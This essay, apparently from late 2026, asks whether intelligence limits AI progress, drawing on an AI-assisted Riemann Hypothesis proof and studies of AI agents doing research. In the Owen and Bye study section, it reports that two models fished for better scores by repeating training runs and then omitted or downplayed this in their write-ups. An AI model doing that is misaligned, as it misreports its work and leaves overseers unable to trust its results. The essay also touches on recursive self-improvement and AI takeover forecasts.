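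Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is true, and that the proof turns those conditional results into theorems. Mathematicians also valued the problem because a proof seemed to require new ideas. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians were pretty sure it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The problem also had a special place in debates about AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis.

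### The proof and the checks

In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann Hypothesis, although Claude had proved something about a related problem. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, totaling about 17 million lines. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude. The code proves the hypothesis and a generalization that covers a family of functions similar to zeta.

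Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called a kernel checks each one against the rules of logic. Nobody has to understand the argument for this to work. But someone could still state the wrong theorem or slip in an assumption, and the kernel could have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out these problems within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

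Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file passed a separate check at Waterloo and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found the same at MIT. So the hypothesis is proved, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof the day before Wang's essay appeared.

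On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which is 99.6% shorter by the figures in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Alpöge had claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he was joking and that the real figure was around 60,000. He also said he had been "yoloing a lot", according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

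As Landymore's title indicates, correctness hasn't satisfied everyone. Many mathematicians want a proof to teach them something, and they doubt the value of one that nobody can follow. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

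These doubts matter a lot to mathematicians but only a little to Wang's argument, since a model can be intelligent enough to find a proof without being good at explaining it. They do complicate his worry about research that people can't understand or monitor. People couldn't understand this proof, but they could confirm in a day that it was right, only because it came in a form that a machine could check.

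### How much did Alpöge contribute?

Wang's inference depends on who had the important ideas in the proof. If Alpöge had them and Claude filled in the details, the proof would mostly be evidence of Alpöge's intelligence. Wang also expects models to automate AI research, and to do that they would have to work without someone like Alpöge.

Alpöge described the division of labor in his note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. The note's timeline runs just under six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge had the pair combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, then guided them to the right counterpart in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

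He gives one example in detail. In 1969 the mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove cases of a similar hypothesis, one about equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so m times over, in the sense that x^m has m zeros at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted this way. If the equation has N solutions, then

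N × m ≤ d

so N is at most d/m, and a large m gives a tight limit. The trouble with whole numbers is that repeated zeros involve derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a number like 7. The ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long when dealing with primes up to X, which means a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments.

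So Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the mathematics, including ideas that surprised an expert. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason to be wary of his praise. But that praise also gives Claude credit for proving the Riemann Hypothesis that he could have claimed himself, and such credit is very valuable to a mathematician.

It's harder to say whether Claude needed Alpöge. Number theorists learn over years how to judge which simplified problem to start from, and they seldom write that down, so in Wang's terms Alpöge may have supplied the know-how. But many other number theorists had similar training and none had proved the hypothesis, so his know-how wasn't enough on its own. One of them, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may have been getting close. He has worked on a different proof for over a decade without AI, though he says his 940-page manuscript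 is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, a proof was within reach of one determined person. Claude's advantage would then be mostly speed, and Wang's remark about the "sheer intellectual might" of Claude's proof would look exaggerated.

The other Millennium problem that AI solved in 2026 has a similar history. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Institute had asked whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September an OpenAI model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the 166-page solution took at least about $15 million of computing. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and they and OpenAI still disagree about what happened.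 Both sides agree that all of the work built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years. Lean played a major role in both projects, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

In both cases, people had found a promising approach and a model took it further than they had. That is a large contribution, because most promising approaches fail, but a researcher also has to find the approach. This might not matter to a company, since one good mathematician could choose directions for many copies of a model. Research would then speed up enormously, but people would still be involved.

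### The problems that models didn't solve

Models can also solve open problems with very little steering. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In most cases no expert chose a toy setting, so the release is better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do alone, although the typical problem was much less famous.

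The success rate was about 9%, including partial progress, which is remarkable for problems that people had failed to solve. But examples picked afterwards can be misleading. A much weaker model with a 1% success rate would still have produced about 40 results from 4,000 attempts, enough to announce one a week for about nine months. Anyone who saw only the announcements would find it hard to tell the two models apart, and might overestimate both.

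The failed attempts are a problem for Wang's slogan in particular. Mathematics requires no laboratory and hardly any access to other people's systems, and most of its knowledge is in print. If a model fails on 91% of open problems in mathematics, a lack of access to systems or experiments can't be the main reason. Some of the problems may be hopeless for anyone, and OpenAI might have solved more with longer attempts, but the obvious explanation is that the model wasn't intelligent enough. That would be true even if the model were far better than any person at this work, so the result counts against the claim that more intelligence would bring little, though it fits the claim that models are intelligent enough to outdo people.

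Benchmarks can hide this. FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. But whoever writes a benchmark question has to know the answer, so somebody had already solved even the hardest FrontierMath questions. The difficulty of open problems has no such limit. A score near 100% on Tier 4 is therefore compatible with a 9% success rate on open problems, even though the two scores belong to different models.

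The complaint about picking examples applies much less to the Riemann Hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, made this point in a response that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it, but that the Riemann Hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

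He's right that nobody chose the Riemann Hypothesis after the fact. But people picked it because it was hard for people, so it may still have happened to suit AI. Alpöge wrote that the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", and a model that has read most of number theory has an obvious advantage in a proof like that. It can also work through thousands of pages of calculation that would exhaust a person.

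### From the hardest problem to all the others

Wang's inference that a model able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis is intelligent enough for easier work, such as AI research, is fair by human standards. Nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, and thousands of people make useful contributions to AI every year.

But human standards have been a poor guide to what is hard for AI. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in about 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams adds that forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. If experts can be so wrong about how hard the problem was for AI, there is little reason to trust how they rank its difficulty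 against other work. Human standards can also make a task look easier for AI than it is. Models do research mathematics but still misread pictures that almost anyone can interpret, as Google's exam showed. Yet many mathematicians felt sure that AI would struggle in their field, and people who feel the same about their own fields could be wrong too.

Success at one hard task can be weak evidence of general ability. People once regarded chess as a summit of human intellect, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it couldn't do anything else, and other kinds of work stayed as they were. The Riemann proof is better evidence, because Claude is a general model that also writes software and finds flaws in cryptography. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is impatient with people who keep finding reasons why the latest feat doesn't count. He writes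 that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. His criticism is fair, but someone can accept the proof as an extraordinary achievement and still ask whether it shows that models are intelligent enough for work in hospitals.

A good reason to doubt that it implies much is that proofs are unusually easy to check. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is

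0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 38,000. If a program tests each step and the model retries the ones that fail, it needs about 100/0.9, or 111, attempts in total. The same unreliable reasoner almost always fails in the first case and almost always succeeds in the second. The checker doesn't do the hard part, because someone still has to think of steps that lead to the theorem. It does mean that success in mathematics requires less reliability than success in a field where mistakes stay hidden. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in it, but the Xena Project reports that only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code.

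Computer checking also makes untidy work acceptable. The first version of the Riemann proof was over 200 times as long as the version Anthropic posted five days later, but the length hardly mattered because a computer checked it. Such excess would be unacceptable in surgery, where unnecessary operations can harm the patient.

Mathematics is also the field where Wang's other obstacles matter least. The main infrastructure is Lean, which is free, and volunteers had spent years building its library, Mathlib, before Claude used it. Mathematicians can try an idea without waiting for anything to grow, for supplies to arrive or for people to consent to take part. A model's success under these conditions must be due largely to its reasoning, so the Riemann proof is the clearest evidence available of raw intelligence in AI.

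For the same reason, the proof is the weakest evidence about other fields. Because it required almost no experiments, it can't show how much experiments matter in medicine or whether a model would choose good ones. Nor can it show that a model given a company's unwritten rules would apply them sensibly. The proof establishes that the best models can reason extremely well when the problem is precise and the information is available. Only a test in a hospital can show whether the same ability is enough there once someone has supplied everything else.

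Williams takes seriously the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract areas like mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the toughest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Wang could accept this. A wedding planner needs to know which cousins aren't speaking and be able to call the caterer and pay a deposit, so Wang would predict that a model without this knowledge and access will struggle. He disagrees with Williams's imagined sceptic only about whether a model given both would plan a good wedding. Wang thinks it would, but the sceptic thinks it might still make poor decisions, such as seating those cousins together.

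The results so far have also had little practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. In late November, rumors spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company's algorithm actually attacks an encryption method that isn't in wide use, and that the algorithm would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

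### Does the method carry over to anything testable?

Yudkowsky replies to the cautious view by arguing that the method is what matters. He expects the techniques behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he points out includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need around 90%, so the material isn't immediately deadly, but the same process can enrich it further. He presumably chose 15% because getting natural uranium to that level takes most of the work of getting it to weapons grade.

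This claim is narrower and better supported than Wang's. It requires only that training by trial and reward works wherever a machine can check the results, not that all problems fall on a single scale of difficulty. Progress in coding and cyberattacks suggests that such training often does work. Mathematics provided further support in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved within hours of each other that two classes of problems called VP and VNP differ, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Two companies reaching the same result suggests that the Riemann proof wasn't a fluke of one mathematician's partnership with one model. P versus NP, a similar but more famous question, was still open in early December.

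The difficulty is that "definitely test" covers very different kinds of test. One of Sutherland's checkers checked the entire 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes. A clinical trial is also a definite test, but nobody can run thousands of them to train a model. So the argument applies to many more fields in principle than in practice, mainly because of the need for experimentation, which is on Wang's own list.

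AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. A program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher, often within hours, so it is much safer to generalize from mathematics to AI research than to medicine. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, and discovering this can take weeks on very expensive computers. The tests are also less reliable than proof checking. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof are guaranteed not to accept a false one, whereas a model can raise its score on a benchmark without getting better at what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

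## Are models intelligent enough to automate AI research?

Wang's forecast depends more on AI research than on any other field. If models can do it, they can produce smarter models, which might then acquire the know-how, connections and experimental results that today's models lack. Otherwise, people will have to keep supplying these things. Wang wrote that models will be intelligent enough to automate "all of AI research", which is a demanding claim because even one essential part that still needs people can limit the speed of the whole.

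### The parts of the work

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its developers removed badly written text from its training data. She first decides whether the question is worth a week of her time. She then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models that differ only in their data. Somebody writes the code, and a cluster of chips runs it for two days. Finally, she judges whether the small difference between the models is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

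| Part of the work | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Intelligence, and know-how about what matters and what has already failed |
| Designing experiments | Intelligence, and know-how about which small tests predict large results |
| Writing the code | Intelligence, and programming know-how that is mostly written down |
| Running it | Computing power, and plumbing such as access to chips and data |
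| Judging the results | Intelligence, know-how about how much results vary by chance, and honesty |

Real research has many more parts. Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They were right about the order, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

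### Designing experiments

The best evidence for Wang's argument comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments when another model writes the code. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip widely used in AI research) and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data, modeling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

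Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budgets as the models and could also use Opus 4.8 to write their code, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. They had four to 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt.

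The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.07 for o1 and 0.03 for GPT-4. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

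Every Researcher had the same chip and model to write its code, so the improvement must come from the Researchers themselves. This supports Wang's forecast about AI research but weakens the idea that more intelligence now brings low returns. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people also benefited from a better model. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

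Progress on TasteVal looks much slower when measured by the quality of the final result. Models' performance relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold, while final performance rose only about sixfold at the fitted rate. The gap can arise because the last improvements take the most work. A model might match the expert's result in half the time and improve on it only slightly in the other half.

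Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the final submissions for originality. None were labeled as having a structural component that didn't already exist in the literature. They then examined about 1,600 experiments from the best runs and again found none. This doesn't necessarily mean that models can't do real research, since none of the human experts invented anything by that standard either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known components and 20% tuned an existing recipe. Perhaps nobody invents much in 40 hours of chip time, or perhaps a lot of useful AI research doesn't require invention.

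The tasks also give models a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if models depend on a clear target.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human runs, the expert first measured how much scores varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

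### Research without a clear score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional credit for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

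They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering wasn't the problem. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed help with only one software bug. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial hypotheses were also close to the authors' own.

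But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, though they knew their papers were below the standard they had been asked to reach. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

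Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. But Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same problems when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

TasteVal also tested Opus 4.8, whose multiplier of 0.84 was close to the best expert's. It was nearly as good as an excellent researcher at designing experiments to improve a given score, but its work fell far below the standard of a good paper when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This suggests that the main gap is in choosing questions and judging results.

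*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested an intermediate case, in which models were given a clear score but needed a new idea. It used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and instructions to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

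Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. The method seems to have come from copying earlier ones that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary by chance along a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

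### Did the agents lack intelligence, know-how or honesty?

A lack of infrastructure can't explain much of this, because the agents had chips, software and money. A lack of know-how is a better explanation. Experienced researchers learn how much evidence a claim needs, when to give up on an idea and how much they can do in a week. Conference papers rarely explain such things, and Wang could reasonably say that Opus 4.8 had never learned them.

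But the agents had access to some of this knowledge. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, including that the agent had picked its examples by hand. The reviewers listed these problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, which suggests that they lacked judgment more than information. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether to call the failures a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into an idea.

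Epoch's follow-up tests are also evidence that a lack of know-how isn't the full explanation. Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments. A researcher who knew the method had worked for its inventors would probably first suspect a mistake in her own version. The models had the central idea, though they may still have lacked some unwritten know-how, since papers leave out practical details.

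Dishonesty doesn't explain the failures, though it means people have to check the work. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents still failed, even though they dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. In Epoch's test, honest write-ups would have reported that the methods didn't work. But an automated researcher that hides its failures could mislead the next one, which would build on false results.

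If know-how was part of the problem, AI companies may be able to supply it quickly, because they employ many of the people who have it. They could also train agents on AI reviewers' judgments, if those reviewers can tell good research from bad. The study doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged them equally well.

Newer models have already overtaken the agents in these studies, and Opus 5.5 is well ahead of Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on Epoch's own work.

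### Computing power as the limit on experiments

Most experiments in AI research are programs run on expensive chips. A company can start a thousand more copies of a model to design experiments, but those experiments all have to share the same chips.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave an account that seems to support both sides of this question. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than bigger training runs, has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of this number have usually been too high. Yet he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

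These statements are compatible because companies use computing power both to train the models they release and to run the experiments that show how to train them. Better methods let a company get more from a training run of the same size, but researchers need a lot of computing power to find those methods. So Kaplan's account supports Wang's view that experimentation is a bottleneck. But it also suggests that good ideas are extremely valuable, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that intelligence is no longer a bottleneck.

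How much smarter or more numerous researchers could achieve with the same chips depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. Ten times as much labor with the same chips then makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, because 10^0.55 is about 3.5. A hundred times as much makes it about 12.6 times as fast. This is more hopeful than the earlier Amdahl example, where experiments set a firm limit, because here extra thought can always make up for some missing experiments. It's still far from proportional.

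TasteVal suggests that some substitution is possible. A researcher who reaches the same result with half the chip time has in effect doubled the company's supply of chips. If that skill doubled every three months, then after a year one hour of chip time would accomplish what 16 hours did at the start. In Tadepalli's model, that alone would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. This is only an illustration, because TasteVal's experiments run on one chip and give quick, clear results, unlike the experiments that matter most at a large company.

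### Has AI research sped up yet?

If models were already close to automating AI research, their developers should be making faster progress. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

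METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. But Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Counting those extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If the overall pace has doubled and effects multiply, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8) with an 80% share, and less than 1.4 times as fast with a share below 50%.

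In its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

However, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly Google released them. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that this means AI helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs on its own.

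The two statements may differ partly because they describe different things. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks, and AI could help it release models faster without making its best models improve faster. Three of the four also came out after Argon, so the later statement covers newer work. But both statements cover Argon, so this doesn't fully resolve the contradiction. The interview also gives a chief executive's impression of products his company sells, which is a reason to trust it less.

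Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI does. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study with Kirgis, warns against reading too much into them. The highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean that AI does a task with full autonomy, is still at 0%. He also expects that even if AI could do every task people can specify, people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. He cites software as a precedent, because many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster.

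That precedent might not hold for AI research, because an AI researcher can often measure whether a change helped, while software companies have to please customers. But AI research also includes deciding what to measure, which is the kind of work Narayanan has in mind.

### The forecasts

METR's estimate for Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, already had some of the earliest dates and moved them closer. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no people than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before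 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much more AI helps them get done | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in model capability | July or December 2027 |
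| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods rely on a lot of the same evidence, much of it from one company. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. When a result is that unlikely under a model, either the model or the result could be wrong. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the mismatch is partly a reason to doubt the estimate, particularly if Tadepalli is right about the chips.

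An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times would be a big deal, though. In Tadepalli's equation, with chips held fixed, it would take about 2.6 times the original amount of research labor. If AI already contributes that much, it doesn't need many more improvements before it does most of the work.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz presents the forecast as one of the main reactions to METR's report, so it presumably depends on the same reading of what is happening inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that when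 progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the date a great deal.

Patel argued in 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back. He still holds that view, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. He thinks AI research is one of the exceptions because, like mathematics, it offers many results that a computer can check. Models could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at other work, and that research would then produce models that are better at everything. He imagines as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

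Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel replied that some good measures already exist. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements found on narrow tests often help with other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

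Wu also argued that progress needs data, which AI can't simply produce for itself. Patel and his colleagues compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from AI researchers finding better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, work that doesn't require experts in other fields. If that's right, automating AI research would also automate much of the work on data.

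However, pretraining loss is a weaker guide than Patel suggests. As Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so a company could make a model much more useful without changing this loss. The other measures are closer to what people mean by intelligence, but models might inflate their scores on them, as they did in Epoch's experiment.

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster, thinks no intelligence explosion is imminent. In Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest picture of such a loop, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce r further improvements, so the total is

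1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. Naam's estimate would correspond to an r of between 0.1 and 0.2, which turns one improvement into only 1.11 to 1.25.

His reasons, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), are that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in its ability should speed up research by less, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out five weeks later, is evidence against the last reason but weakens the others less. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

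Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about r, which nobody has measured directly. If models do only short pieces of the work, people still set the pace and r stays small, but r could rise sharply once models can do the last few parts. The results of Kirgis and colleagues are especially important because choosing questions and judging results may be among those last parts. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

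Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, doubts that this is the right question. In his preface, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and is improving so quickly that it will probably be strongly superhuman in most or all of them soon, with or without an intelligence explosion. If Smith is right, Wang could be right that superintelligence is coming even if models don't automate AI research as he expects. But progress without an explosion would give people more time, and it wouldn't explain why Wang thinks the next year will be decisive.

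## How quickly can know-how and experiments be supplied in other fields?

An AI researcher can often test an idea within a week, while a cancer specialist may wait years to find out whether a drug keeps patients alive. Wang's conclusion covers both fields, so his timetable depends on how fast people or models can supply know-how, connections and experimental results in work that involves bodies, laboratories and institutions. Several writers agree with him that intelligence isn't the main shortage in such work, and expect slow progress for that reason.

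### The same premise and a slower future

*Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) made this case for medicine four months before Wang's essay. Teslo works on clinical-trial policy and argues that regulation and trials will limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI, however much money goes into faster laboratory research. By her figures, trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug.

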